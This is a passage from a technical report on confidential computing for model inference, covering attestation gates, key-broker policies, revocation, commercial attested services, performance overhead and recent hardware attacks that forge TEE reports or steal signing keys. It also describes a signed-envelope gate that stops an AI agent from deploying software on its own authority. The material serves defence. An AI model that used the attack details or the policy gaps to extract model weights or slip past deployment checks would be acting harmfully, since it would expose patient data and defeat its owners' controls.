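| Before deployment | Signed claims about how people and systems built, tested and scanned the files | The owner's release system | The files never reach the server |
| Before loading | Evidence that the server is genuine and runs an approved loader | The owner's key broker | The weights stay encrypted |
| Before traffic | Evidence that the server has loaded the approved model | The hospital's client software | The server gets no patient records |

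### Before deployment: claims about the files

Suppose the owner built its medical model on a base model from a public download site. Files in some model formats can run code as soon as software opens them, so a malicious base model could attack the owner's computers before anyone asked it a question.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a promotion gate to catch such files. The gate is a form of admission control, an automatic check that decides what may enter an environment. It checks two sets of claims. Training claims describe how someone made the model, including its data, code and software environment. Release claims describe how to use it safely: the file format, any custom code, security scan results and the permissions it needs. The training claims are signed together with the file's hash, so nobody can attach a good model's history to a bad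 file.

The gate then allows, quarantines or blocks the model. In the paper's example, a team downloads an unsigned model in a format that can run code. The gate quarantines it and records what would fix the problem, such as a signature or a safer format. The team may then open the file in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. If the file tries to contact an outside address, the gate can block the model. Quarantine is useful because many public models lack complete signed claims, and a gate without that option would have to admit or reject them all.

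This is a four-page position paper with an evaluation plan but no results. Tan and colleagues concede that static scans can't fully detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a rare input triggers. They plan to measure coverage as the share of attack steps at which at least one of the gate's rules fires. A gate that quarantined every file would score 100%, so coverage will mean little without the false-alarm rate on clean files, which they also plan to measure.

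### Three signatures for one deployment

The owner's software needs a check too. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) describes one for AI agents that can request a deployment but have no authority to carry it out.

The agent first tells a central hub what it wants to deploy, and the hub issues a random ID for that request. The agent takes the ID to the build system, the code-review system and the security scanner. Each returns an envelope containing its findings, the request ID and an expiry time, signed with its own key. The agent can carry these envelopes but can't forge them. The hub checks all three and applies a fixed rule:

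deploy = tests passed AND test coverage ≥ 80% AND approvals ≥ 2 AND unresolved comments = 0 AND critical vulnerabilities = 0 AND high-severity vulnerabilities = 0

The sample envelope from the build system lists 94.2% coverage, which is the share of the code that the tests ran. One unresolved reviewer comment would still stop the deployment. The agent also couldn't submit last week's clean scan, because that scan's envelope has a different request ID. If every condition holds, the hub deploys the software itself or gives the agent a narrow, signed permission to do so.

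Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that the hub confirms who signed a claim but doesn't check whether it is true. A compromised scanner can sign "0 vulnerabilities" for anything. The facts can also change between the check and the deployment, and the expiry time only limits how long that gap can last.

All three envelopes contain process claims, which describe what people and systems did to the software before it ran. An attestation report describes what a machine is running. Version 3 could have a perfect set of envelopes while the hospital's server runs version 2, so the owner needs both kinds of evidence and a hash to connect them.

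The sample envelope has no hash of the build, and the sample rule doesn't require one. An owner who adopts this design should put the same hash in all three envelopes and then add it to the key broker's list of approved measurements. Otherwise, the owner might deploy a different build from the one the scanner checked.

### Before loading: the key broker's policy

The key broker has to turn the server's report into a yes or no. It does this with an appraisal policy, a set of conditions that the evidence must meet. For the hospital's server, the policy might be:

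release key = valid signature chain AND fresh nonce AND debug off AND firmware ≥ minimum AND approved measurements AND 8 of 8 GPUs in confidential mode

Every condition has to hold, because each one excludes a machine that could pass all the others.

| Condition | What could get the key without it |
|---|---|
| Valid signature chain | A simulator on an ordinary computer |
| Fresh nonce | A machine that replays a report from last month |
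| Debug off | A genuine server whose memory the operator can read |
| Minimum firmware | A server that the operator has rolled back to a flawed release |
| Approved measurements | A genuine server with a loader that copies the weights to disk |
| 8 of 8 GPUs in confidential mode | A server with seven protected GPUs and one exposed |

The owner would also add the customer's identity, so that nobody else could get the key by renting an identical server.

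The policy can require exactly eight GPUs because NVIDIA's *Configuring Multi-GPU Passthrough Support* requires the operator to assign all of a server's GPUs and switches to the same confidential virtual machine. The switches must pass too. In NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example*, the software marks the GPUs as ready for work only after attesting the switches. The broker can send evidence for all eight GPUs in one request, which is the most Intel's checking service accepts. The service passes the evidence to NVIDIA and returns an overall result with details for each GPU.

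The weights stay encrypted until the broker releases the key, so none of these conditions covers them. The broker can check only the measured loader, which will check the weights later. This is enough for the owner, who encrypted the weights, but the hospital needs the third gate.

*Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, from Confidential AI, the company that develops C8s, describes the same order of events. The owner gives the customer an encrypted disk volume and gives the broker the key and a policy. The policy names the approved container and its startup arguments, so the same container with different arguments gets no key. The arguments matter because they could turn on request logging or change the sampling settings without changing the container's hash.

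### Two policies in Confidential Containers

The RATS architecture divides the broker's decision between two policies. The verifier's owner sets the policy for judging the evidence, and the relying party's owner sets the policy for acting on the result.

Confidential Containers, an open-source project for running containers in confidential virtual machines, follows this division. NVIDIA's *Attestation* describes the project's broker software, Trustee, as three services. One handles key requests, one checks the hardware evidence, and one stores reference values. The project's *Policies* describes two policies, each matched to the job of the service that applies it. The attestation policy sets how evidence is compared with reference values, and the resource policy sets which secrets a machine may have.

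The verdict can be "affirming", "warning", "contraindicated" or "none", and it comes with scores for particular aspects of the machine. For example, a score of 2 for executables means only approved programs loaded during startup. The owner could require an affirming verdict and this score before releasing the weight key, and set looser conditions for a less valuable secret.

Trustee refuses requests without valid TEE evidence, but its default resource policy accepts any real TEE, whatever software it runs. A thief running a weight-copying program in a genuine confidential virtual machine would satisfy this policy. To prevent this, the owner has to supply reference values and require an affirming verdict. The stricter sample policies in the documentation check the verdict only for the processor, so the owner of the hospital's model would have to add a check for the GPUs.

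A third policy limits which requests the host can send to the software inside the virtual machine, such as a request to open a command line. The hardware evidence includes a hash of the configuration containing this policy, so the broker can refuse a virtual machine that has the wrong policy.

### C8s: deciding which containers may start

Kubernetes has a control plane that decides which containers run where. The cloud company often operates this control plane, so C8s treats it as hostile and lets it request any container but not approve one.

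This requires a check beyond the launch report. An overview diagram in *C8s* includes the deployed application in the launch measurement, but in the detailed design, containers arrive after launch. Confidential AI points out that two applications on the same confidential server would therefore have identical launch reports. If the broker relied on those reports alone, any program on the hospital's server could request the weight key.

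When C8s protects a whole server as one confidential virtual machine, a program inside that machine checks each container's hash against a signed list before letting the container start. By default, C8s instead gives each pod, a small group of containers that run together, its own confidential virtual machine. The check happens inside the pod, using either a list of permitted hashes or the customer's public key. With a public key, the customer can approve a new container by signing it, without changing the launch measurement.

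The C8s key broker releases a key only if the virtual machine's measurement and firmware are acceptable, the container is on the signed list, and the policy for that key permits that combination. The last condition keeps one owner's application from getting another owner's key when both run on the same hardware.

C8s can deliver the key in two ways. In the recommended mode, the model's owner runs a service that checks the report independently and encrypts the key for that pod alone. The C8s broker passes on the encrypted key but can't read it, and the owner can refuse any release. In the fallback mode, the broker fetches the key in readable form from the owner's existing key store and forwards it, so an attacker inside the broker could copy it. Many cloud key stores support only the fallback mode, and the owner of an expensive model would have good reason to run the extra service.

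The owner doesn't have to use one of these products. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* accepts any Kubernetes setup that produces the same evidence, enforces the same policy and supports the same protections.

### Passports and background checks

In the background-check model, the owner's broker forwards the server's evidence to a verifier and gets the verdict back. In the passport model, the server delivers the signed verdict to each hospital computer. The choice affects what happens when the verifier is offline or changes its verdict.

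The background check suits the key broker, which makes decisions infrequently and can't take back a key after releasing it. The broker gets a verdict based on the verifier's current policy, but it can't release keys while the verifier is offline. It also handles the raw evidence, which may contain sensitive details about the server.

A passport still works during an outage, but it can be out of date. If the verifier starts rejecting a firmware version at noon, a server running that firmware can keep presenting the favorable verdict it received at 11:00 until that verdict expires.

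Birkholz and colleagues also describe a combination, in which a relying party obtains a verdict through a background check and gives it to the server to use as a passport. The owner's broker could do this for the hospital's server. But the broker would get that verdict before the weights were loaded, so the hospital would still need one obtained after loading.

### Before traffic: is the approved model loaded?

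After the server loads the weights, the hospital's client software requests a second report. It checks that the report lists either the hash of the version the doctors tested or a loader that accepts only that version. It also checks that the connection's key belongs to the attested software. It sends a patient record only if both checks pass.

With many servers, it is easier to turn a passing verdict into a workload credential, a short-lived certificate that a program shows to other programs. In C8s, the load balancer forwards requests only to servers with such a certificate. A hostile control plane could add a rogue server to the list of destinations, but the load balancer would send it no patient records. The hospital's client checks the load balancer's own attestation and relies on the certificates for the servers behind it.

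Edgeless Systems takes a similar approach in its Contrast software, which issues certificates only to virtual machines whose measured configuration is on a permitted list. Spina and colleagues suggest connecting attestation to SPIFFE, an existing standard for workload credentials, so that a server must pass attestation to get or renew a credential.

In the RATS architecture's terms, the certificate is a passport, because the server gets it once and shows it to others, although *C8s* calls its arrangement a background check. C8s issues the certificate before it delivers the weight key, so the certificate shows that the approved container is running, but not that it has loaded the right weights. The hospital would still need the second report or a loader that stops on a mismatch.

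### When the checks disagree

The hospital's server may pass some checks and fail others. Spina and colleagues give fixed rules for combining the results. If any check returns FAIL, the overall verdict is FAIL. If none fails but a runtime check returns ALERT, the verdict is ALERT, and the server keeps its permission while someone investigates. Otherwise the verdict is PASS. A layer that the deployment doesn't use is marked N/A and doesn't affect the verdict.

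| What happened | Platform | GPUs | Image | Kernel | Programs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | PASS | PASS | PASS | PASS | PASS | PASS |
| A program behaves unusually while operators are still learning what is normal | PASS | PASS | PASS | PASS | ALERT | ALERT |
| One of the eight GPUs fails | PASS | FAIL | PASS | PASS | PASS | FAIL |
| The deployment has no runtime checks | PASS | PASS | PASS | N/A | N/A | PASS |

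The first and last rows have the same overall verdict, even though the last server might have had a rootkit for a month. The draft requires the server to disclose which layers are active, and the hospital's policy should reject a PASS if any layer the hospital needs is inactive. The owner also has to mark GPU attestation as required, because otherwise a machine with no GPU gets N/A for the GPU check and can still pass.

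Nobody can override a FAIL verdict, but people set the standards that determine each verdict. Chip makers and the cloud company contribute to the firmware requirements. The platform vendor and the application operator share control of the software list, and the operator alone decides what counts as normal behavior at runtime.

### Taking permission back

Suppose that in the second month, the doctors find that version 3 misreads certain dosages, and the hospital's committee withdraws its approval. The owner deletes the weight key from the broker, which stops any new server from loading version 3. But the hospital's server already has the key and the decrypted weights in memory, and the broker cannot remove them.

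Spina and colleagues recommend revoking keys after a FAIL, so that the workload "effectively becomes inert". This can work for software that must fetch a key for every batch of data, but a model server that loads its weights once can keep answering questions after the keys are revoked. To stop it, the hospital and the owner have to cut off something it needs continually.

The quickest way is to stop the traffic at the load balancer or in the hospital's client software. But this works only if nobody can reach the server by another route.

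The credential issuer can also refuse to renew the server's certificate. C8s relies on this because it has no separate way to revoke a certificate. It issues certificates that last for hours and repeats the attestation before each renewal, so a server running a version no longer on the list has no valid certificate once its current one expires. The client also has to close old connections, because an encrypted connection can stay open after the server's certificate expires.

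The third option is a lease. The measured software erases the weights and stops unless it receives new permission every few minutes. Unlike the other two, a lease can protect the owner even if the operator cuts the server off from the network. But it depends on the software enforcing the lease and on a clock that the operator can't slow down.

Spina and colleagues recommend that credentials last no more than two or three times the reporting interval, or up to 180 seconds at the default setting. At two requests per second, the choice of lifetime has these effects:

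| Certificate lifetime | Most requests after approval is withdrawn | Longest issuer outage the server can survive |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 360 | 3 minutes |
| 4 hours | 28,800 | 4 hours |

The server can't distinguish an issuer that refuses to renew a certificate from one that is offline, and the certificate expires in both cases. A hospital that wants a short certificate lifetime therefore needs a very reliable issuer. Alternatively, it can use a longer-lived certificate and block traffic directly when it withdraws approval.

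After a FAIL, Spina and colleagues recommend replacing the virtual machine instead of repairing it. The replacement doesn't inherit any permission from the old one. A FAIL also cancels earlier signed statements that the server met particular security requirements, even if they haven't expired. These measures can't recover weights that someone has already copied.

### Who controls the approved list?

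Whoever controls the reference values can let in any software. Confidential Containers' *Reference Values* explains that someone other than Trustee's administrator may provide the values, and that they should normally be signed when they arrive.

Spina and colleagues split control of the list of approved values between the platform's vendor and the customer. The vendor sets the values for the kernel, operating system and monitoring programs, which the customer can't override, and the customer sets the values for its own applications. A customer's employee with stolen or misused credentials could then approve a bad application but not a modified kernel.

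In C8s, the build system supplies the hashes of containers, and the cluster's operator signs the list of those that may run. The certificate service shows outsiders only the current and previous lists. An operator could therefore approve a container that leaks data, run it for an hour, and then publish two more lists so that the service no longer shows the approval. The designers leave a full public history for later work. Until then, an owner who runs the separate key service can refuse containers that the operator has approved.

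To replace a flawed loader, the owner must first add the new loader's measurement to the list, then move the servers over, and finally remove the old measurement. If the owner adds the new measurement after moving the servers, the updated servers can't get their keys. If the owner forgets to remove the old one, an attacker can still use the flawed loader.

Firmware updates need more care because the operator can't always undo them. According to NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, an eight-GPU Hopper system that has moved to firmware version 1.8.0 or later can't return to 1.7.1 or earlier. If the hospital's operator installs 1.8.0 while the owner's list contains only the measurements for 1.7.1, the server can't load the model until the owner approves the new measurements. The operator and the owner should agree on each update beforehand and test it on a spare server.

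### The cost of refusing

Birkholz and colleagues list three ways the passport process can fail. The verifier can reject the evidence, the relying party can reject the verdict, or the verifier can be unreachable. A strict policy has to refuse the server when the verifier is unreachable, even though nobody has found anything wrong with the server. Otherwise, an attacker could get a bad server accepted by blocking its connection to the verifier.

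Strict rules also make small error rates matter more. The hospital's server has one processor, eight GPUs and four switches, so a full check covers 13 devices. If each device wrongly failed one check in 100,000 and the server checked them all every minute, the server would wrongly fail about once every five days. Each time, the owner would have to start a new virtual machine and load 140 gigabytes again. A policy could reduce these failures by allowing a retry when a device produces no report, while still refusing at once when a report contains a wrong measurement.

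C8s runs two copies of its certificate service so that renewals can continue if one fails. If both fail at once, the signing key is lost, and the operator has to verify a new service by hand before any server can get a certificate from it.

The hospital also needs a plan for when the model isn't authorized to run. For patient summaries, doctors can read the full records, which is slow but safe. If the hospital came to depend on the model for something more urgent, it would need a second approved server, preferably with a different operator. NVIDIA acknowledges that confidential computing doesn't stop an operator from shutting a workload down.

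## What do working confidential inference services attest, and at what cost?

The hospital could buy inference from a company that has built in these checks, instead of renting a server and assembling them itself. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, sells businesses an encrypted version of its Model Vault. Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Google's Private AI Compute handle requests too demanding for a phone. Meta has a similar service, Private Processing, whose connections to attested machines had a security flaw.

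| | Cohere | Apple, on Google Cloud | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Intel or AMD processor, one NVIDIA H100 | Intel processors, NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs, Google's Titan security chip | AMD processors, Google's own AI chips (TPUs) |
| What the attestation covers | Firmware, kernel, containers, GPU firmware and driver | Software from the firmware up to the application | Software from the first changeable startup code up to the operating system |
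| Who checks it | The customer's proxy, with Intel or NVIDIA | The user's device | Google's internal services |
| Does the user's side refuse an unapproved server? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the server can't use the right key |
| Can outsiders inspect the code? | Yes, apart from some firmware | Apple has promised to publish all binaries | Auditors can; the public gets hashes |
| Is the model identified? | Not in a field of its own | Not in Apple's announcement | Not in Google's technical brief |

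### One request through Cohere's Model Vault

A hospital that chose Cohere would run a small program, the OHTTP proxy, on its own network and send its questions to that program. OHTTP (Oblivious HTTP) encrypts each request so that machines along the way can forward it but not read it. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes two routes, depending on the processor.

On Intel hardware, the confidential virtual machine creates an encryption key pair and puts the public key in its evidence. It gets a nonce from Intel Trust Authority, Intel's verification service, and replies with fresh evidence about the processor and GPU. If the evidence satisfies the registered policy, the service returns a signed token containing the policy's name and hash. The token lasts a few minutes, so the machine has to keep renewing it.

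When a doctor starts a session, the proxy fetches the token and the public key. It checks Intel's signature, the expiry time, the policy result and whether the key belongs to the attested machine. If any check fails, the proxy refuses the connection and sends nothing. Otherwise it encrypts the doctor's question with the key. The load balancer reads only a header with the model's name and forwards the request. The virtual machine then decrypts the question, runs the model and encrypts the answer. Busy customers may have several such machines, any of which can answer because they share keys. According to Cohere's *Encryption & Key Management*, a machine shares its keys only with others that have passed attestation.

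On AMD hardware, the proxy sends its own nonce, receives the raw evidence and checks it on the hospital's computer against AMD's certificates, without involving Intel. It still relies on NVIDIA's service to check the GPU's measurements.

On both routes, the hospital depends on a proxy written by Cohere and a policy published by Cohere. Cohere signs its policy releases and records them in a public log, so it would leave a trace if it approved software that copied records. Cohere's *Calling an Encrypted Vault over the API* recommends keeping the proxy on a fixed version in production, which lets the hospital review each update before installing it. Cohere also hosts a proxy for demonstrations, but a hospital that used it would give Cohere its records in readable form.

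Intel can also supply evidence that its checking service runs unmodified code inside SGX enclaves. This helps against a rogue employee at the service, but the evidence comes from Intel's own chips, so the hospital still has to trust Intel.

### What Cohere measures

The AMD attestation chain is longer than the table suggests. According to Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment*, the hardware's launch measurement covers Microsoft Azure firmware. That firmware runs a virtual TPM, which records the kernel, startup settings, read-only file system and container policy. The hospital therefore depends on the cloud company's firmware. Cohere's *Security Model* acknowledges that some firmware and virtual devices from the chip makers and cloud platform are closed source, so attestation can confirm their version but outsiders can't read their code.

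The rest of the code is easier to inspect. In September 2026, Cohere still planned to open the full serving software (Kerner, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see*, 2026). Cohere's documentation now describes the code as open and reproducibly built, so the hospital could rebuild it and compare the measurements.

The two routes handle old firmware differently. On AMD, the firmware should be at or above the policy's minimum version. On Intel, an "OutOfDate" status produces a warning instead of a failure, so a cautious hospital would have to add its own rule.

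Cohere's short-lived tokens wouldn't reveal a rootkit installed after startup, because each new token is only a fresh signature on measurements taken at startup. Cohere nevertheless says that the tokens reflect the machine's current state.

The evidence is weakest on which model is running. Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* states that changing the model changes the measurements. This would be true if the measured image contained the weights or the measured software checked them, but none of the listed fields contains a model name or a weight hash. The hospital could not tell version 3 from version 4 unless Cohere showed which measurement belongs to which model.

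Cohere's Python package returns each answer with a certificate covering the policy, processor, GPU and software behind that answer. Cohere doesn't say the certificate contains hashes of the question and answer, so it appears to identify the machine but not the specific exchange.

The hospital's 70-billion-parameter model wouldn't fit in this service at full size. Cohere's *Supported Models* lists its smaller models and open ones such as Gemma and Qwen, each running on one H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. The four-bit version of the hospital's model, at 35 gigabytes, would fit, but Cohere would have to agree to host it.

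### What an iPhone or a Pixel checks

In 2024, Apple announced Private Cloud Compute, which runs on servers with Apple's own chips. Its central promise, quoted by Willison (2024), is that devices send data only to servers that attest to running software listed in a public transparency log. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let researchers check the log, download the binaries for each release and run a release in a virtual machine. SecurityWeek reported that Apple also released the source code of key components, including the ones that validate attestations and enforce the log on devices.

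In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced the service's extension to Google's data centers. Because Apple controls neither the buildings nor the chips there, it requires that outsiders be able to inspect the host's software, even though the TEE is supposed to protect the workload from the host. Apple therefore trusts confidential computing less than Cohere does. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, write that Apple and Google built an open-source host stack to allow this inspection.

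Apple keeps a tamper-evident ledger of every Google Cloud machine in the service. For components that could leak user data, it requires attestation from at least two independent vendors, so one stolen signing key shouldn't be enough to fake a server. Apple said in June that it would phase in these protections during a summer preview.

Google's Private AI Compute runs Pixel phone features such as Magic Cue, which offers timely suggestions, and transcript summaries in the Recorder app (Google, *Private AI Compute*). A Pixel checks servers differently from an iPhone. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025), a review Google commissioned from the security company NCC Group, explains that the phone has a built-in public key. A Google service holds the private key and uses it only for servers that have a token from Borg Prime, Google's central job scheduler. Borg Prime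 issues the token after checking the server's attestation.

The phone therefore rejects a server that can't use the key, but it relies on Google to have read the hardware report. A dishonest administrator would have trouble getting past this arrangement, but Google as a whole could have Borg Prime issue a token to a modified server that copied user data elsewhere. Anderson and colleagues consider this power unavoidable because Google builds the TPUs that process the data in readable form.

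That argument is only partly convincing. The chip's maker could always cheat, but it doesn't have to be the only party that checks the servers. If phones compared the hardware evidence with a public log, Google would have to subvert its hardware or publish the bad software, and either is harder than issuing a token.

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) lists outside inspection of the attestation evidence as planned for later releases. For now, Google publishes hashes of its server applications before they handle traffic. The NCC Group review took 100 person-days and included source code. It excluded the AMD platform and the phone apps, so it didn't cover the software that is supposed to refuse a bad server.

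### Protecting the records and protecting the weights

Cohere, Apple and Google all present their services as protection for the user's data. The 2025 design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic treats protecting user data and protecting the model's weights as independent features, so a service can have either one alone.

The hospital's records stay hidden from the cloud company only if they are decrypted inside the TEE. In one version of the design, the company decrypts each request before passing it to the TEE, so it can read every record, though the weights can still be secure. In the other version, the hospital's client encrypts each request with a key from the attestation document, so only the TEE can read it. The design also allows the model's owner and the cloud company to share the program's source code only with each other, in which case the hospital has to trust their claim that the program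 doesn't save its data.

For the weights, the main choice is where to keep the decryption key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places.

| Where the key is kept | Advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud company's key service | It may already support attestation policies | An attacker with the owner's administrator account can edit the policy and decrypt the weights |
| The owner's own machine | An attacker in the cloud account can't edit the policy | The owner may make mistakes in building it or in checking attestation |
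| Inside the TEE | The key never leaves protected memory | The key may be lost at shutdown, because some TEEs have no permanent storage |

A report by the research organization RAND sets five security levels for model weights. The top two, meant to resist attackers up to the most capable governments, effectively require the third option. They also require a TEE that resists physical attacks. Under this design, even the owner of such a dangerous model might give up access to the readable weights, which would mean training the model inside a TEE as well. A simpler precaution is to keep the key service disconnected except when a server needs to load the model.

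The design treats the accelerator as a single device and leaves out the links between GPUs. This is a large omission for a model split across eight GPUs, and encrypting those links is one of the main sources of overhead.

### The main APIs of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

The gap that *Beyond Training* found at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google concerns requests to their models, although Google's customers could already use confidential virtual machines in Vertex AI's development environment. The September 2026 survey relied on documentation saved on May 22, so it would miss anything launched after that date. It also left out Azure, treating it as OpenAI's product with Microsoft's controls added.

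The survey estimates that the technique is two to three years from general use and attributes the delay to product decisions rather than missing technology. Google's example supports this: the company runs attested inference for Pixel phones and hosts Apple's service, but its main developer interface lacks the feature. Customers may give providers a reason to change. Kerner cites reports that NVIDIA, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton restricted their use of Anthropic's models in September after Anthropic changed its data retention policy.

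### How much slower is it?

The most detailed measurements come from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, by two researchers at Confidential AI, the company behind C8s. They ran the same models with protection on and off on a server with an Intel processor and eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. Their figures are independent of NVIDIA's, which come from a server with the newer B300, but Confidential AI also sells confidential computing.

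| Measured by | Model and hardware | Workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential AI | MiniMax-M2.7 on 4 B200s | 32 requests at once; 1,024 tokens in, 2,048 out | 1.5% |
| Confidential AI | MiniMax-M2.7 on 8 B200s | The same | 2.8–3.6% |
| Confidential AI | MiniMax-M2.7 on 8 B200s | The same, but 256 tokens out | 14.4% |
| Confidential AI | Qwen2.5-72B on 1 B200, patched software | 32 requests at once; ten combinations of lengths | Median 1.2%, worst 6.5% |
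| Confidential AI | Qwen3-8B on 1 B200, unpatched software | 16–64 requests at once | 34.4–38.9% |
| NVIDIA | Qwen3.5-397B on a B300 server, patched software | 4–256 requests at once; 1,024 tokens in, 1,024 out | 2.0–7.5% |
| NVIDIA | The same | The same, but 8,192 tokens in | 1.0–3.6% |

NVIDIA advertises that protected inference reaches "up to 98%" of normal performance. Its 14 results range from 92.5% to 99% and average about 96%, so 98% is close to the best case. The two sets of figures broadly agree for well-tuned software on large models.

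Latency follows the same pattern. With 64 requests at once, the unpatched Qwen3-8B server took 409 milliseconds to produce its first token instead of 259, and 8.28 milliseconds for each later token instead of 5.48. On a 120-billion-parameter model that avoids the software problem, the first token took 1,454 milliseconds instead of 1,421, and each later token took 22.17 instead of 21.81. NVIDIA's overhead per later token was 0.9% to 8.1%.

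### Where the time goes

The GPU's arithmetic is about as fast with protection as without it. The delays arise where data or commands cross between chips.

The processor sends the GPU a stream of small commands, and in confidential mode it has to encrypt each one. This raises the time per command from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. In one test, the inference software vLLM sent about 185 commands for each step of generating text:

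185 × (15.7 − 3.45) ≈ 2,270 microseconds

The measured delay was 2,280 microseconds per step, and throughput fell by a third. Recording a sequence of commands in advance reduces the delay because the processor can then start the whole sequence with a single command. In a synthetic test, this cut the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

The unpatched Qwen3-8B server also lost time when the software copied new tokens back from the GPU after each step. Normally the GPU starts its next step during the copy, but in confidential mode it waits. A patch that moves the copying to a separate thread removes nearly all of this loss. The same GPU can therefore lose 39% or less than 1%, depending on the software version, so buyers should ask which version produced a quoted figure.

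The third overhead comes from encrypting traffic between GPUs, and software can't remove it. Encryption slows these links by roughly 10% to 18%. GPUs exchange the most data while processing the prompt, so a long answer spreads the overhead over more tokens. Using fewer GPUs also reduces it. MiniMax-M2.7 had about half as much overhead on four GPUs as on eight, and still delivered 94% of the eight-GPU throughput.

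The hospital's summaries have long inputs and short outputs, which is close to the case with high overhead. With about 32,000 tokens in and 256 out, MiniMax-M2.7 lost 14.5% of its throughput when several GPUs shared the attention calculation, the step that relates each token to earlier ones. The same loss would reduce the hospital's two requests per second to 1.7. Qwen3.5-397B lost only 1.9% when each GPU handled attention alone. The researchers attribute the smaller loss to this arrangement, but the two tests also used different models and numbers of GPUs. Both tests ran without some standard optimizations, so the losses in production could be smaller.

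Loading the model is slower too. In one test, copying data from the processor to a GPU ran at 3.5 gigabytes per second instead of 51.6. If eight GPUs each loaded 17.5 gigabytes in parallel at the slower speed, the hospital's model would take only five seconds to load, compared with 140 seconds to hash the weights. The researchers didn't measure how long attestation or starting the virtual machine took.

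Confidential mode also turns off the GPU's detailed timing and profiling because they could leak secrets, so engineers have a harder time finding out why a server is slow. It blocks direct transfers between GPUs in different servers, which makes it harder to spread a very large model over several machines.

None of these figures describes Cohere's service, which uses the older H100. Cohere calls its slowdown "modest" and gives no number. Each model runs on one GPU, so encrypted links between GPUs don't slow it down, and the size of the slowdown probably depends most on whether Cohere has patched its software. At launch, a company director told Kerner that encryption added nothing to the price. But Cohere charges by the GPU-hour, so a slower GPU still makes each answer more expensive. On a fully loaded GPU, a 3% loss of throughput would raise the cost per answer by about 3%, and a 39% loss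 would raise it by 64%.

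## Can a report be forged or come from the wrong machine?

All the checks so far assume that the hardware signs only true measurements and that the report comes from the server that will receive the patient records. Since September 2025, researchers have shown how each assumption can fail. A forged report has a valid signature but describes software that isn't running. A relayed report accurately describes a machine other than the one the hospital is connected to.

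### Six attacks in fourteen months

Five of the attacks in this table can produce forged reports. Skyfall can't, but it can read secrets from a machine whose report is true. WireTap, TEE.fail and DDRop each need an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot.

| Attack | Access needed | Systems affected | Result | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, September 2025 | An interposer in the server | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | A stolen Intel signing key | Intel: outside the threat model |
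| TEE.fail, October 2025 | An interposer and control of the host's software | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with newer DDR5 memory | A stolen Intel signing key; on AMD, keys from a program inside the virtual machine | Intel and AMD: outside the threat model |
| Fabricked, April 2026 | Control of the hypervisor and startup firmware | AMD SEV-SNP | Forged reports; reading and changing protected memory | AMD acknowledged the flaw |
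| DDRop, September 2026 | A brief visit to fit an interposer, and control of the host's software | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Forged reports and access to protected memory on TDX; less on AMD | Intel and AMD: outside the threat model |
| Mior, November 2026 | Control of the hypervisor and startup firmware, and a device such as a graphics card | AMD SEV-SNP; tested on one Zen 5 chip | Forged reports; reading and changing protected memory | AMD: firmware dated August 12, platform update due in December |
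| Skyfall, November 2026 | Control of the hypervisor | AMD SEV-SNP | Reading some protected data | AMD: microcode dated August 12, platform update due in November |

Neither WireTap nor TEE.fail has a CVE number, the public identifier that security scanners use to look up known flaws. The hospital's IT department could scan everything it owns without learning about either one.

### Stealing the key that signs the reports

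Server processors encrypt their memory, but the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext until the encryption key changes. Someone watching the memory traffic can't read the data but can see when a value repeats. *TEE Anchor* (2026) names this as a major cause of TEE.fail and of Battering RAM, an earlier interposer attack.

When a program signs something, the values it fetches from memory depend on its private key. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues observed a fully updated Intel server signing a single report and recovered the key from the pattern of repeated values. Their equipment cost under $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors as affected.

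The essay *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, whose author works at the blockchain company Ritual, says WireTap takes under 45 minutes and TEE.fail about 15. The TEE.fail researchers used the key they obtained to sign a TDX report full of nonsensical measurements, and it passed verification at Intel's highest trust level.

A stolen key works on any computer, so the thief never has to touch the hospital's server, and guards at the operator's building wouldn't stop them. They could buy a server with a suitable Intel processor, extract its key at home, and intercept the hospital's connection. Their machine would then present a report with all the approved measurements, and the hospital's client would send it patient records.

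On AMD processors, Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine, but did not extract AMD's report-signing key. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only way to extract the secret that AMD's EPYC Milan processors use to derive that key. The key also depends on the chip's firmware versions, so anyone with the secret should be able to calculate the key for any version, including one the chip has never run.

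### Getting genuine hardware to sign a false measurement

An attacker can also corrupt what the hardware signs without stealing the key. When an AMD server starts, its security processor fills in a table that records who owns each page of memory. The motherboard's startup firmware, which AMD treats as untrusted, sets some of the rules that route data around the chip. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) showed that malicious firmware could misdirect the security processor's writes and leave the table incomplete. The host could then turn on debugging for a customer's virtual machine or forge its attestation reports.

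The researchers told AMD about Fabricked in August 2025, and Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* dates the public disclosure to April 2026. The attack needs no physical access, so it falls within AMD's own threat model.

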